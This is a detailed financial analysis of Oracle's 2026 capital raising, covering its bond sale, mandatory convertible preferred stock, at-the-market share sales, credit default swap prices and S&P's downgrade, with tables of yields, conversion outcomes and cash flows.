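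A large order book can be a poor guide to later prices, as September's sale shows. Orders for those notes peaked at nearly $88 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025). That was 4.9 times the amount on sale, compared with 5.0 to 5.2 times in February. Yet spreads on the September notes widened by 60 to 80 basis points over the following months. When the yield on a ten-year bond rises by 0.7 percentage points, its price falls by about 5%, or a year's interest.

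Oracle raised $25 billion in a day in February while two agencies had negative outlooks on its rating. The order book does not show how much more investors would have lent, or on what terms they would lend again.

### The extra yield for buyers

Investors who wanted to lend to Oracle could instead have bought its older bonds from other investors. A company therefore usually offers a slightly higher yield on new bonds than on its existing ones, and the extra yield is called a new-issue concession. IFR reported that Oracle's banks took a cautious approach, which included offering such concessions on the new notes.

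The concession on the ten-year notes was probably small by the end of the day. Before the announcement, Oracle's existing ten-year bonds traded at about 175 basis points over Treasuries. Spreads on its existing bonds then narrowed by around 30 basis points, which would have brought the ten-year bonds to about 145, the same as the final spread on the new notes. These figures are rounded, so there could still have been a concession of a few basis points.

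Oracle still paid more than similarly rated companies. Bonds from US companies with ratings in the BBB range paid about 95 basis points over Treasuries on average, according to TwentyFour Asset Management. Oracle's ten-year notes paid 50 more, though its ratings were in the middle of that range. On $25 billion of debt, 50 basis points comes to $125 million a year. That average covers bonds of many maturities, so the comparison is approximate, but investors considered Oracle riskier than its ratings implied. The Star wrote that Oracle's debt had traded "like junk" for weeks before the sale.

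### Why the older bonds rose

Oracle's existing bonds rose in price even though a large sale of new bonds often pushes down the price of a company's older ones, because investors need room for the new debt. Oracle was already the largest non-financial issuer in Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade corporate bonds, with about $95 billion of debt there, and the sale added more than a quarter to that.

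The most likely reason is that investors had expected Oracle to borrow more. The Star reported that some had estimated it would sell $40 billion to $60 billion of debt during the year, well above the $25 billion it planned to raise in a single sale. Bank of America's analysts thought that knowing the size and timing of Oracle's borrowing helped other technology companies too. Citing the analysts' note, Lichtenberg and Roytburg reported that spreads on Meta's bonds narrowed by about three basis points.

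TwentyFour Asset Management concluded that Oracle's bonds had fallen since September more because investors feared further bond sales than because of any weakness in the company's business. The rally supports that view, though the planned equity raise and the unchanged ratings could also have lifted the bonds.

Morgan Stanley's analysts expected a good first reaction but remained cautious about the longer term, because the buildout would take several years and much more money. They had thought Oracle would not issue equity until it was in greater danger of a downgrade to junk, according to The DESK.

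By June, Oracle's bonds had given up some of their gains. They rallied again on 11 June after Oracle repeated that it expected to sell no more bonds in 2026, while its shares fell. Even then, its 6.9% bonds due in 2052 yielded 209 basis points more than Treasuries, Mutua (2026) reported. That spread was wider than the 195 basis points on the forty-year notes in February, although the 2052 bonds mature fourteen years sooner and investors normally accept a smaller spread on a shorter bond.

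### Credit default swaps

Credit default swaps work much like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and if the company defaults, the seller covers the loss on an agreed amount of its bonds. Traders quote the fee in basis points of that amount. At 100 basis points, five years of protection on $10 million of Oracle's debt costs $100,000 a year.

The fee gives a rough estimate of how likely investors think a default is. The usual assumption for unsecured bonds is that bondholders would recover 40% of their money in a default, so the seller would lose 60% of the amount covered. Dividing the fee by 0.6 gives the implied yearly risk of default, so a fee of 60 basis points implies a risk of 1% a year. The estimate usually overstates the real risk, because sellers also charge extra for taking on the risk.

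The price of five-year swaps on Oracle's debt fell 17% on 2 February (Roytburg, 2026, *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’*), but the fall was temporary. The table gives prices from before and after the bond sale, and the default risk calculated from each price using the method above.

| Date | Price in basis points | Yearly cost of covering $10 million | Implied default risk per year |
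|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | 80 | $80,000 | 1.3% |
| Late March 2026 | 199 | $199,000 | 3.3% |
| 11 June 2026 | 156 | $156,000 | 2.6% |
| 4 December 2026 | 385 | $385,000 | 6.4% |

The November price was already the highest in about two years, according to Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025). The March price, an intraday figure reported by GMT8 Press (2026), was above the previous peak, set in December 2008 during the financial crisis. Oracle had sold no bonds in the eight weeks since its February sale, so new Oracle bonds cannot explain that rise.

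Some of it may have had little to do with Oracle's own finances. Bloomberg's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025) described traders using Oracle's swaps to hedge or bet against the whole AI boom, because few other large technology companies had borrowed so heavily for AI or had such low ratings. Investors can buy a swap without owning any Oracle bonds, so heavy buying by people worried about AI in general can raise the price even if Oracle is no more likely to default.

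By December, though, Oracle's bonds had weakened badly too. On 4 December the swaps reached a record 384.87 basis points after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. The yield on Oracle's bonds due in 2031 reached 8.47% that day. The interest rates on February's fixed-rate notes did not change, so Oracle was still paying 6.850% on those due in 2066.

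## The $5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock

Oracle also priced its preferred stock on 2 February. Investors paid $5 billion for stock that pays a dividend of 6.50% a year until about 15 January 2029 and then converts into common shares. Oracle does not have to repay the $5 billion. The number of common shares investors receive depends on Oracle's share price at the time, and those shares may be worth much less than investors paid.

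### What investors bought

Oracle issued 50,000 preferred shares, each with a liquidation preference of $100,000. That is the amount a holder could claim if Oracle were wound up, after all its lenders and before its common shareholders. Few individuals could buy a $100,000 share, so Oracle deposited the shares with Equiniti Trust Company, which divided each into 2,000 tradable fractions called depositary shares. Oracle sold 100 million depositary shares at $50 each, and the sale closed on 5 February, according to a filing by Oracle (2026). They trade on the New York Stock Exchange under the symbol ORCL-PRD.

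| | One depositary share | Whole issue |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid by investors | $50 | $5 billion |
| Dividend in a full year | $3.25 | $325 million |
| Dividends from 5 February 2026 to 15 January 2029 | About $9.57 | About $957 million |
| Fewest common shares on conversion | 0.2499 | 25.0 million |
| Most common shares on conversion | 0.3124 | 31.2 million |

The share counts are before adjustments. Mandatory convertibles normally adjust the counts for events such as stock splits, which would otherwise change what holders receive.

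Oracle can pay the dividend in cash, common stock or a mixture of the two, with limits on how much stock it can use. Paying in stock would save cash but create new shares on top of those in the table. *'One of the Worst Decisions in Business History'* (Phillips, 2026) gives a closing price of $97.52 for Oracle's common stock on 4 December 2026. At that price, a full year's dividend would take about 3.3 million new shares.

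### How the conversion works

The conversion rule uses two share prices. The lower one, $160.06, was the closing price of Oracle's common stock on 2 February. The upper one, $200.07, is 25% higher. For each depositary share, the holder will receive:

- 0.3124 common shares if the price is below $160.06, however low it is
- $50 worth of common shares if the price is between $160.06 and $200.07
- 0.2499 common shares if the price is above $200.07

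Each fraction is $50 divided by one of the two prices. On the day of the sale, $50 would have bought 0.3124 common shares, which is also the most Oracle will deliver.

The table shows the outcome at three possible share prices in January 2029. The lowest, $116, is what investors paid when Oracle sold more common stock in November, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). The last column shows the result for someone who instead put $50 into common stock at $160.06 and collected dividends of $2 a share each year.

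| Share price at conversion | Common shares received | Value of those shares | Value with preferred dividends | $50 of common stock, with dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $116 | 0.3124 | $36.24 | $45.81 | $38.08 |
| $180 | 0.2778 | $50.00 | $59.57 | $58.07 |
| $250 | 0.2499 | $62.48 | $72.04 | $79.94 |

At a stock price of $116, the holder loses $13.76 on the shares and earns back $9.57 in dividends. At $180, the shares are worth the $50 the holder paid, so the dividends are the whole profit. At $250, the holder also makes money on the shares, but less than an owner of common stock would.

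Mandatory convertibles normally set the number of shares using an average share price from the last few weeks before conversion, rather than the price on one day. This makes it harder for a brief market swing or a large trader to change that number.

### Who bears a fall and who gets the gain

If the common stock falls below $160.06, the shares that holders of the preferred stock will receive lose value in proportion. The $9.57 in dividends offsets a moderate fall, so a buyer at $50 breaks even if the common stock is at about $129, 19% below its price on the day of the sale.

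The cap on the number of shares protects Oracle's existing shareholders. If Oracle had promised $5 billion worth of stock at any price, it would have to issue 51 million shares at a share price of $97.52 instead of 31.2 million, and more if the price dropped further.

The existing shareholders also get the gain between $160.06 and $200.07. As the price rises through this range, Oracle delivers fewer shares for each $50. At the top, it delivers 6.2 million fewer shares than at the bottom, a difference worth $1.25 billion at $200.07. Above that price, the number of shares stops falling and preferred holders start to gain again, at four-fifths of the rate they would have earned by investing the same money in common stock.

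The same bargain can be described in terms of call options, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. A preferred holder in effect owns 0.3124 common shares, has sold a call on all of them at $160.06, and owns a call on 0.2499 shares at $200.07. The call the holder sold is worth more than the one the holder owns because it covers more shares at a lower price, and the extra dividends compensate the holder for the difference.

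### Why investors accepted this

The preferred stock's main attraction was its income. A $50 depositary share paid $3.25 a year, while $50 of Oracle's common stock paid about $0.62, based on an annual dividend of $2 a share. Over the life of the security, the difference comes to about $7.73, or 15% of the purchase price. A preferred holder therefore does better than a common shareholder unless Oracle's stock ends above about $185. Investors who wanted to own Oracle but expected its stock to rise modestly or fall had reason to choose the preferred.

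The dividend looks less generous compared with Oracle's bonds. Its fixed-rate notes due in 2029 pay 4.550%, and their holders get all their money back unless Oracle defaults. Preferred holders get about two percentage points more a year but take the full risk of a fall in the stock.

The bankers on the deal told IFR that it attracted many kinds of investors, including ordinary stock funds, funds that look for high dividends, and investors who usually buy corporate debt but can also hold securities that behave partly like stock.

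Convertible arbitrage funds bought it too. These funds buy a convertible security and sell borrowed common shares of the same company. If the common stock falls, they gain on the borrowed shares roughly what they lose on the convertible. They also collect the convertible's higher dividend. Their selling can push down the common stock around the time of a deal. If such funds had bought half of Oracle's issue and sold a quarter of a common share for each depositary share, they would have sold 12.5 million shares, worth about $2 billion. That could explain only a little of the fall in Oracle's stock that week.

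Although the common stock was dropping, the hedge fund manager who bought the preferred stock told IFR that it was "positive to get clarity on their financing".

### Why Oracle did not sell a convertible bond

A company that issues an ordinary convertible bond, as Amazon did, must repay the holders in cash if its share price stays low, which is often when new lenders are hardest to find.

Suppose Oracle had instead sold $5 billion of convertible bonds that holders could exchange for 25.0 million shares in January 2029. With the stock at $116, those shares would be worth $2.9 billion, so holders would ask for their $5 billion in cash. Under the preferred stock, Oracle would give holders 31.2 million shares worth $3.6 billion and no cash. At that price, the preferred stock would leave existing shareholders about $1.4 billion better off, before dividends and interest.

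Oracle pays for this protection through the dividend. Buyers of an ordinary convertible accept very low interest, such as the 0.75% on Amazon's notes, because they can get their money back. Oracle would have had to pay more than Amazon because its credit is weaker. At 2%, for example, $5 billion of convertible bonds would have cost $100 million a year, compared with $325 million for the preferred stock. The difference over almost three years is about $660 million, and Oracle could also have deducted the interest from its taxable profit.

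At $250 a share, Oracle would have gained nothing from that extra cost, because holders of either security would receive 25.0 million shares. The preferred stock was therefore the better choice mainly if Oracle's managers worried about a low share price in 2029 or about adding $5 billion to the debt that rating agencies count.

### Compared with selling common stock

Oracle could also have raised the $5 billion by selling more common stock. At $160.06 a share, that would have taken 31.2 million shares, which is also the most it may issue when the preferred stock converts. With the preferred stock, Oracle will pay about $773 million more in dividends before 2029 but issue up to 6.2 million fewer shares if the price rises. The shares saved will be worth more than the extra dividends only if the stock ends above about $185. If it ends below $160.06, Oracle will have paid the extra dividends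 without issuing any fewer shares.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the preferred stock because companies usually have to offer a discount to sell billions of dollars of common stock at once. In November, Oracle's $116 offering price was 11.2% below the previous Friday's close of $130.67. At the same discount in February, raising $5 billion would have taken about 35.2 million common shares, 3.9 million more than the preferred stock can convert into at most. At $97.52 each, the additional shares would be worth about $380 million, roughly half of the extra dividends. Oracle might have needed a smaller discount in February, when investors were less worried about the company. It also planned to sell its other new shares gradually at market prices, which avoids a single large discount but takes longer and leaves the price uncertain.

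### Early conversion and takeovers

Holders can convert before 2029, but most have little reason to, because they would normally receive only the minimum of 0.2499 common shares. With the common stock at $97.52, those shares would be worth $24.37, while the 0.3124 shares due at that price in 2029 would be worth $30.47. Holders who convert early also give up the remaining preferred dividends. Even if the common stock were far above $200.07, a holder who waited would receive the same 0.2499 shares and collect $3.25 a year until then, compared with about $0.50 a year in dividends on the common shares.

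A takeover could end the arrangement before holders had collected most of the dividends. Suppose another company bought Oracle for $180 a share in cash in early 2027. A holder who could convert into only 0.2499 shares would get $44.98 and lose almost two years of dividends.

The terms of the preferred stock protect against this. Holders of mandatory convertibles can usually convert during a set period around the takeover, receiving a number of shares that depends on the takeover's date and price. They also usually receive a payment for the dividends they would have earned until the normal conversion date. Companies use similar terms in ordinary convertible bonds, since a cash takeover also ends those holders' chance of further gains from the stock.

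### What happens if Oracle skips a dividend

Oracle can skip a preferred dividend without defaulting, unlike an interest payment on its notes. But unpaid dividends accumulate, so Oracle still owes them later. Until it has paid them in full or set aside the money or shares to do so, it generally cannot pay dividends on its common stock or buy back common shares or other preferred stock of equal rank.

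This restriction gives Oracle a strong reason to pay the preferred dividend. Oracle had 2.88 billion common shares in June 2026, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), so a common dividend of $2 a share costs it about $5.8 billion a year. If it stopped paying the $325 million preferred dividend, it would also have to stop paying the common dividend, which is almost eighteen times as large. If it were short of cash, it would more likely cut the common dividend first, or pay the preferred dividend in stock.

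In a bankruptcy, Oracle would have to pay its lenders first, which might still leave nothing for the preferred stockholders. After their shares convert into common stock, they have no priority over other common stockholders.

### How Oracle priced the sale

Citigroup led the sale. The banks offered investors a dividend between 6.25% and 7.25%. The size of the deal and the 25% gap between the two conversion prices were already fixed, so the dividend was the main term left for investors to negotiate. They had one day to place orders, and Oracle settled on 6.50%. A 7.25% dividend would have cost Oracle another $37.5 million a year.

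Oracle did not give the banks a greenshoe, the option they get in most sales of this kind to buy up to 15% more. With a greenshoe, the banks sell 115% of the planned amount at the start. If the price then falls, they buy the extra 15% back in the market, which supports the price. If it rises, they use the option and the company issues more.

Oracle's sale had no greenshoe, an option for underwriters to buy additional shares. A full greenshoe would have brought the sale to $5.75 billion and added almost $49 million a year in dividends. IFR saw its absence as a sign that Oracle wanted to raise a specific amount. Oracle could still raise more equity by selling common stock through its at-the-market program as soon as the preferred sale closed.

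The sale was one of the largest ever of convertible securities, though smaller than the $5.75 billion mandatory convertible that the aircraft maker Boeing sold in late 2024. Boeing used a larger equity sale to pay down some of its debt, while Oracle was trying to limit new borrowing as it continued to spend.

Larger deals soon followed. Alphabet's issue in June was more than three times the size of Oracle's, and Meta's in October was two and a half times the size. Alphabet's dividend was only a quarter of a percentage point below Oracle's, although Alphabet's finances were far stronger. Holders of mandatory convertibles receive shares rather than repayment, so the company's credit matters less to them than to bondholders. The dividend also depends on the conversion terms and on how much investors expect the stock to move.

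### How the preferred stock has traded

Buyers hoping for a quick profit on the preferred stock had a poor first week. By Friday, 6 February, Oracle's common stock had fallen to $136.48, which made 0.3124 shares worth $42.64. The depositary shares ended February at $45.84, according to Upstox's *Oracle Share Price* (2026), and Stock Analysis' *Oracle Corporation (ORCL.PRD)* (2026) lists a closing price of $45.11 for 2 April.

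They then rose sharply with the common stock. They gained 32% in May to end the month at $64.26, and they peaked at $70.41. A buyer at $50 who sold at the end of May made almost 29% in under four months, before dividends. In June they lost 30% and ended the month at $45.07. After a partial recovery in August, they fell in each of the next three months and had reached about $33.40 by 4 December.

The table compares each depositary share with the 0.3124 common shares it would convert into if the common share price were low. For 2 February, it uses the depositary shares' $50 issue price.

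| Date in 2026 | Common stock | Value of 0.3124 common shares | Depositary share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | $160.06 | $50.00 | $50.00 | None |
| 30 October | $130.67 | $40.82 | $41.20 | $0.38 |
| 4 December | $97.52 | $30.47 | $33.40 | $2.93 |

On 30 October, investors paid only $0.38 more for a depositary share than for the common shares, although the depositary share was due to pay about $7.18 in dividends by January 2029. The difference was small because preferred holders would give up gains if Oracle's stock recovered to more than $160.06. By 4 December the common stock was much further below that price, so the dividends mattered more relative to those gains. The exact price difference that day is uncertain because Upstox also listed a price of $34.24.

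Between the sale and 4 December, the depositary shares lost 33% of their value and the common stock lost 39%. Dividends that had built up by then, about $2.70 on each depositary share, reduced the losses to roughly 28% and 38%.

The common stock would have to rise about a third from $97.52 by January 2029 for the original buyers to recover the $50 they paid per depositary share, even counting all their dividends. Someone who bought a depositary share at $33.40 on 4 December would break even if the common stock were at about $85.

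## The $20 billion of common stock sold on the open market, February to September 2026

Oracle raised the last $20 billion of its plan by selling new common shares on the stock market in the summer of 2026. It could have started on 5 February but sold none before June. Its results for the summer give the total it raised but not the number of shares or their average price. Other figures suggest that it sold about 135 million shares at an average of about $148.

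### How the program worked

Oracle appointed five banks as its sales agents on 2 February: Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan. Under Oracle's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), the banks sell shares only when Oracle instructs them to. Each instruction sets the maximum number of shares to sell, the sale dates and, if Oracle wishes, a minimum price. A bank can decline an instruction. If it accepts, it must make reasonable efforts to sell the shares within those limits, but it does not guarantee any sales.

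Suppose Oracle tells a bank to sell up to 3 million shares a day for two weeks at no less than $145. If the stock trades around $150, the bank sells the shares on the market throughout the day, among other orders. For a day when the bank sells all 3 million, Oracle issues the new shares on the next business day and receives about $450 million, minus a commission of up to 0.50%, or about $2.25 million. If the stock drops to $144, the bank stops selling, and Oracle can lower its minimum price or wait.

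People who buy Oracle stock on the New York Stock Exchange cannot tell whether they are getting a new share from Oracle or an existing one from another investor. After each day's trading, the banks tell Oracle how many shares they sold and for how much. Oracle promised to publish the totals at least once a quarter, so investors might learn of the sales months later.

Oracle or any of the banks could suspend the sales at any time by notifying the other side. Oracle could sell all, part or none of the $20 billion in stock, and could spend the money on almost anything, including debt repayments and dividends.

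The agreement also let a bank buy a block of shares from Oracle and resell them, which would have required a separate prospectus. It allowed for an amendment to add forward sales like the one Meta used in October, but Oracle probably made little or no use of them, since it received the whole $20 billion within a single quarter.

According to IFR, the program was one of the largest of its kind, behind only a $21 billion program that the bitcoin-holding company Strategy set up in late 2024.

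### Compared with a single large offering

The usual alternative is an underwritten offering, in which banks agree to buy all the new shares at a set price and resell them to investors. Oracle did this in November 2026, selling 86.2 million shares at $116 each, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes for Nov. 4* (2026).

| | Open-market sales, summer 2026 | Single offering, November 2026 |
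|---|---|---|
| Amount of common stock | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Price | The market price at each sale | $116, or 11.2% below the previous Friday's close |
| Commissions and other costs | About $91 million (0.46%) | About $100 million (1%) |
| Time needed | Several weeks | A few days |
| Money certain in advance | No | Yes, once Oracle and the banks had agreed on the price |

The difference in price matters much more than the difference in fees. Oracle raised about $1.3 billion less by selling 86.2 million shares at $116 instead of Friday's $130.67. Existing shareholders bore that cost, part of which came from the stock falling on Monday as investors reacted to the news, and the rest from a discount the buyers negotiated.

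Open-market sales also carry a hidden cost, because steadily adding new shares to the supply tends to push the price down a little. If Oracle's selling lowered its average price by 1%, that cost it about $200 million, more than twice the commissions and other expenses. A reduction of about 6% would have cost as much as the gap in November, which was on a sale half the size.

A single offering also ends the uncertainty quickly. *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Oracle's shares fell on the day of the November sale, then rose 6% the next morning, once investors knew that Oracle had the money. With the open-market program, investors knew from February that up to $20 billion of stock was coming but did not know when. Traders call this expected supply an overhang. Oracle warned buyers in February that the expectation of further sales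 alone could lower its share price.

The main advantage of the open-market program was that Oracle could wait for a better price and stop selling if the market fell. This flexibility was most useful while Oracle had plenty of cash. A company that needs $20 billion by a certain date cannot keep delaying its sales, and if its share price drops, it has to sell more shares to raise the same amount.

### Four months without a sale

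On 10 March, Oracle (2026) told investors that it had not begun the stock sales, and it had still sold no common stock by the end of May. In its annual results on 10 June, Oracle (2026) reported $5 billion of equity financing for the fiscal year, the size of the preferred stock sale. It repeated its plan to sell $20 billion of common stock, now as half of the roughly $40 billion it expected to raise in fiscal 2027.

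Oracle's shares fell roughly 10% in after-hours trading that evening, Quartz (2026) reported. Seo Sang-young, a researcher at Mirae Asset Securities, told Herald Business that investors were worried about dilution and Oracle's future cash flow. The $20 billion stock sale had been public knowledge since February, so investors were more likely reacting to the other $20 billion and Oracle's spending plans, or realizing that the stock sale was now close.

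Oracle gave no reason for the delay in its March or June results, so any explanation is an inference. Four seem plausible.

Oracle's shares fell in the first week of February, so it would have had to issue 17% more of them to raise the same amount. Waiting for a recovery made sense, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because Oracle still did not sell when the stock recovered in May.

Oracle did not urgently need the money from the common stock sale in the spring. It had just raised $30 billion from its notes and preferred stock. After capital expenditure of $35.1 billion between December and May, it still held $31.9 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of May. Customers had also begun to pay in advance for some of the chips in their contracts.

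Investors can sue a company that sold them stock while it knew something important that they did not. Companies therefore usually avoid selling in the weeks before they publish results. For Oracle, that would have ruled out late February to 10 March and late May to 10 June. Oracle might also have been reluctant to sell shares while it was privately negotiating the large AI contracts behind most of the $85 billion rise in its RPO that spring.

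By waiting until June, Oracle could count the $20 billion toward its funding for fiscal 2027, when it expected to spend more than in fiscal 2026. This explains little of the wait on its own, since cash raised in May would have paid for the same equipment.

The explanation that best fits the dates is that Oracle did not need the money and was limited in when it could sell. That would explain why Oracle passed up the higher price in late May, just before its results, but not why it then sold so quickly. The rating agencies may have influenced the pace, since S&P cut Oracle's rating in July and new equity was one of the few ways to improve its balance sheet quickly.

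### When the shares were sold

In its results on 10 September, Oracle (2026) announced that it had completed the $20 billion stock sale during the June to August quarter.

The dividend gives one indication of how much stock Oracle had sold by 10 July. Oracle paid $1,565 million in dividends during the quarter, about $81 million of it to holders of the preferred stock, which leaves $1,484 million for common stock. At $0.50 a share, that amounts to about 2.97 billion shares. The dividend went to everyone who owned the common stock on 10 July, so by then Oracle had roughly 88 million more shares outstanding than the 2.88 billion it had reported in June. Some of the increase probably came from stock awards to employees, but Oracle had most likely sold more than half of the $20 billion by that date.

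The other is the average number of shares that Oracle used to calculate its earnings per share, which counts a share that exists for only half of the quarter as half a share. The average was 2.966 billion, 86 million above the June count. By 12 October Oracle had 3.02 billion shares, according to Google's stock quote page, 140 million more than in June. Dividing 86 million by 140 million gives 61%, so the average new share existed for about 56 of the quarter's 92 days. Oracle would have issued it around 6 July.

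The two methods agree fairly well. Oracle probably started soon after its June results and sold most of the stock by the end of July. If it started on 11 June, its banks must have sold about 4 million shares a day over the 19 trading days before the dividend date.

### How many shares, and at what price

The increase of 140 million shares also gives a rough count of the shares sold. Both totals are rounded to the nearest 10 million, so the true increase could be from 130 million to 150 million. The increase also includes shares that Oracle issued to employees. Oracle sold no common stock between the end of November 2025 and June 2026, and its share count rose by only about 7 million in that period. At that pace, employees would have received about 5 million shares over the next four months, leaving about 135 million for the open-market program.

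Dividing $20 billion by 135 million shares gives an average price of about $148. The average would be $133 if Oracle sold 150 million shares, or $167 if it sold only 120 million because employees received more stock than usual that summer.

The table shows Oracle's share price over the period and how many shares the company would have needed to sell at each price to raise $20 billion.

| Date in 2026 | Price of common stock | Shares needed to raise $20 billion |
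|---|---|---|
| 30 January | $164.58 | 122 million |
| 2 February | $160.06 | 125 million |
| 6 February | $136.48 | 147 million |
| End of February | About $146 (estimate) | 137 million |
| 2 April | About $144 (estimate) | 139 million |
| End of May | At least $177 (estimate) | At most 113 million |
| End of June | About $144 (estimate) | 139 million |
| 12 August | About $153 | 131 million |
| 12 October | $137.86 | 145 million |

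The August price comes from SentiSense's *Oracle Announces $40B Raise with OpenAI Supplier Ties* (2026) and was recorded after the stock rose about 5% that day. The estimates are the price of Oracle's depositary shares divided by 0.3124. This gives a fair estimate of the common share price because each depositary share trades at close to the value of 0.3124 common shares when the common stock is somewhat below $160.06.

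The common stock was well above $160.06 at the end of May, so the calculation for that date is different. A depositary share should not be worth more than 0.3124 common shares plus the remaining dividends of about $9. The depositary shares closed the month at $64.26, so the common stock must have been worth at least $177.

The share price at the end of June supports the estimate of $148. Oracle issued the typical new share about a week later, and it probably sold some of the earlier ones at higher prices in mid-June, while the stock was still falling.

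Oracle's own selling may have contributed to that fall but cannot account for most of it. A drop from $177 to $144 a share would have cut the company's market value by about $95 billion, nearly five times the value of all the stock Oracle was selling.

### What waiting cost

Whether Oracle lost money by waiting depends on when it could otherwise have sold.

At the 2 February share price, Oracle would have issued 125 million shares to raise the $20 billion, about 10 million fewer than it probably did. At $148 each, those 10 million shares were worth roughly $1.5 billion. But Oracle never had the chance to sell at the 2 February price, because the program opened on 5 February and the shares had dropped to $136.48 by the next day.

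A more realistic alternative was to sell gradually between February and early April. At prices of $144 to $146, Oracle would have issued 137 million to 139 million shares. That is slightly more than the estimate for the summer, but the gap is well within the margin of error, so waiting barely changed the number of shares issued.

Oracle missed a better opportunity to sell in May. At the stock's price at the end of that month, raising $20 billion would have taken at most 113 million shares, at least 22 million fewer than Oracle probably issued. But a sale of this size takes weeks and the stock rose during the month, so Oracle could have achieved only part of that reduction. The depositary shares started May at about $49, which suggests that the common stock was then still below $160. Selling steadily through May would also have meant selling until the end of the quarter, when Oracle already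 knew a good deal about its results.

If Oracle had waited until November, when investors paid $116 a share, it would have needed to issue many more shares, 172 million, to raise the same amount.

A single offering in the summer would probably have cost more too. At an 11.2% discount to $148, Oracle would have received about $131 a share and issued 152 million shares, 17 million more than the estimate for its open-market sales. Buyers might have accepted a smaller discount than in November, but they would have had to take twice as much stock at once.

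### Where the money went

Oracle received $19.9 billion after costs. The table shows what happened to it during the quarter, based on Oracle's cash flow statement.

| June to August 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Stock sales, after costs | +$19.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$5.4 billion |
| Repayment of notes and loans | −$4.2 billion |
| Dividends | −$1.6 billion |
| Repayment of short-term equipment financing | −$0.8 billion |
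| Other items | −$0.3 billion |
| Increase in cash | +$7.6 billion |

Oracle's capital expenditure was $28.5 billion, but its free cash flow was much less negative than that because customers paid $11.4 billion in advance under contracts of the kind Oracle had described in March. Without the stock sales, its cash would have fallen by about $12 billion, to $19 billion, including cash it could use only for certain purposes. Oracle could therefore have got through the summer without selling stock, but it would have had much less cash left for the rest of a year in which it planned to spend heavily.

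Oracle's stockholders' equity rose from $43.1 billion to $67.2 billion in three months. Most of the increase came from the new shares, and much of the rest came from profit. Debt fell from $129.5 billion to $125.3 billion. At the end of August, Oracle held $37.1 billion in cash and marketable securities. About two months later, it sought another $20 billion from investors.

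## The July rating cut and the further $20 billion raised in November

In February, Oracle said it wanted a solid investment-grade balance sheet and did not expect to sell more bonds in 2026. By early November, it had sold another $10 billion of bonds. All three agencies still rated it investment grade, but S&P's rating was the lowest in that category.

### The June forecast

Oracle's free cash flow for fiscal 2026 was minus $23.7 billion, almost exactly what analysts had forecast in February. Capital expenditure was $55.7 billion, above the planned $50 billion, but operating cash flow rose 54% from the previous year to $32.0 billion.

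The outlook for the next year had changed much more. In June, Oracle forecast capital expenditure of up to $95 billion for fiscal 2027, including spending that customers would repay, according to Outlook Business' *Oracle forecasts 95 bn in capex for FY27*.

Oracle expected to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, including the $20 billion of common stock it was about to sell on the open market. It did not say how it would divide the other $20 billion between debt and equity. It expected to issue no more debt in calendar 2026, a broader statement than the one it made about bonds in February. Fiscal 2027 runs until the end of May 2027, so investors could reasonably expect any new bonds to come between January and May.

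### Why S&P cut the rating

On 9 July, S&P lowered Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk, with a stable outlook. It estimated that Oracle's yearly cash deficit could widen to $42 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). In February, analysts had expected a deficit of $21.4 billion for fiscal 2027.

After talking to Oracle, S&P raised its forecast of the company's fiscal 2027 capital expenditure from $60 billion to $95 billion. On a call about the downgrade on 13 July, S&P said it was routinely "playing catch up" with such forecasts, according to Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*.

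S&P also had doubts about the business of renting out computing power for AI, which it described as capital-intensive, with no lasting advantage over competitors and an uncertain path to profit. Stanciuc reported that roughly half of Oracle's contracted revenue depended on a single customer. That fits the $300 billion OpenAI contract, which equaled 47% of Oracle's $638 billion of RPO at the end of May.

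Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade corporate debt, more than any other non-financial company except Amazon. A fall to junk would have removed these bonds from the index, and funds that follow the index sell bonds that drop out of it. But the index uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so another cut by S&P alone would not have removed Oracle's bonds.

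### Whether S&P's figures support investment grade

Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, argued in September that S&P should have cut the rating further. S&P had called Oracle an outlier among investment-grade companies and acknowledged that Oracle's current financial ratios were not at investment-grade level. It kept Oracle at investment grade because it expected the AI contracts to produce plenty of cash in their third, fourth and fifth years.

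Koharki objected that S&P's own forecasts barely supported that confidence. The table shows the changes S&P forecast between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2028.

| | Forecast change, 2022 to 2028 | 2028 level as a multiple of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +239% | 3.4 |
| Debt | +412% | 5.1 |
| Interest cost | +271% | 3.7 |
| Free cash flow | −32% | 0.7 |

S&P also expected Oracle's free cash flow, the cash left over after its investments, to be negative from 2025 through 2027. Oracle would also have five times as much debt as in 2022.

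Koharki found the interest forecast especially hard to believe. If debt grows to 5.1 times its old level and interest to only 3.7 times, the interest paid on each dollar of debt falls by about 28%. He argued that this would require much lower interest rates, although lenders normally charge more as a borrower's finances weaken.

Leases are a more likely explanation. Oracle owed about $76 billion in May 2022, so five times as much would be almost $390 billion. Its notes and loans came to only $129.5 billion in May 2026, and it didn't plan to borrow nearly enough to make up the difference. S&P's debt figure for 2028 therefore almost certainly includes a large amount of data center leases. If S&P counted the leases as debt but left their cost out of interest, the ratio would fall even if Oracle's borrowing rates didn't.

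In Oracle's favor, S&P also forecast that cash flow before investment would grow by 400% to 450%, about as fast as debt. The ratio of debt to that cash flow would then be roughly the same as in 2022.

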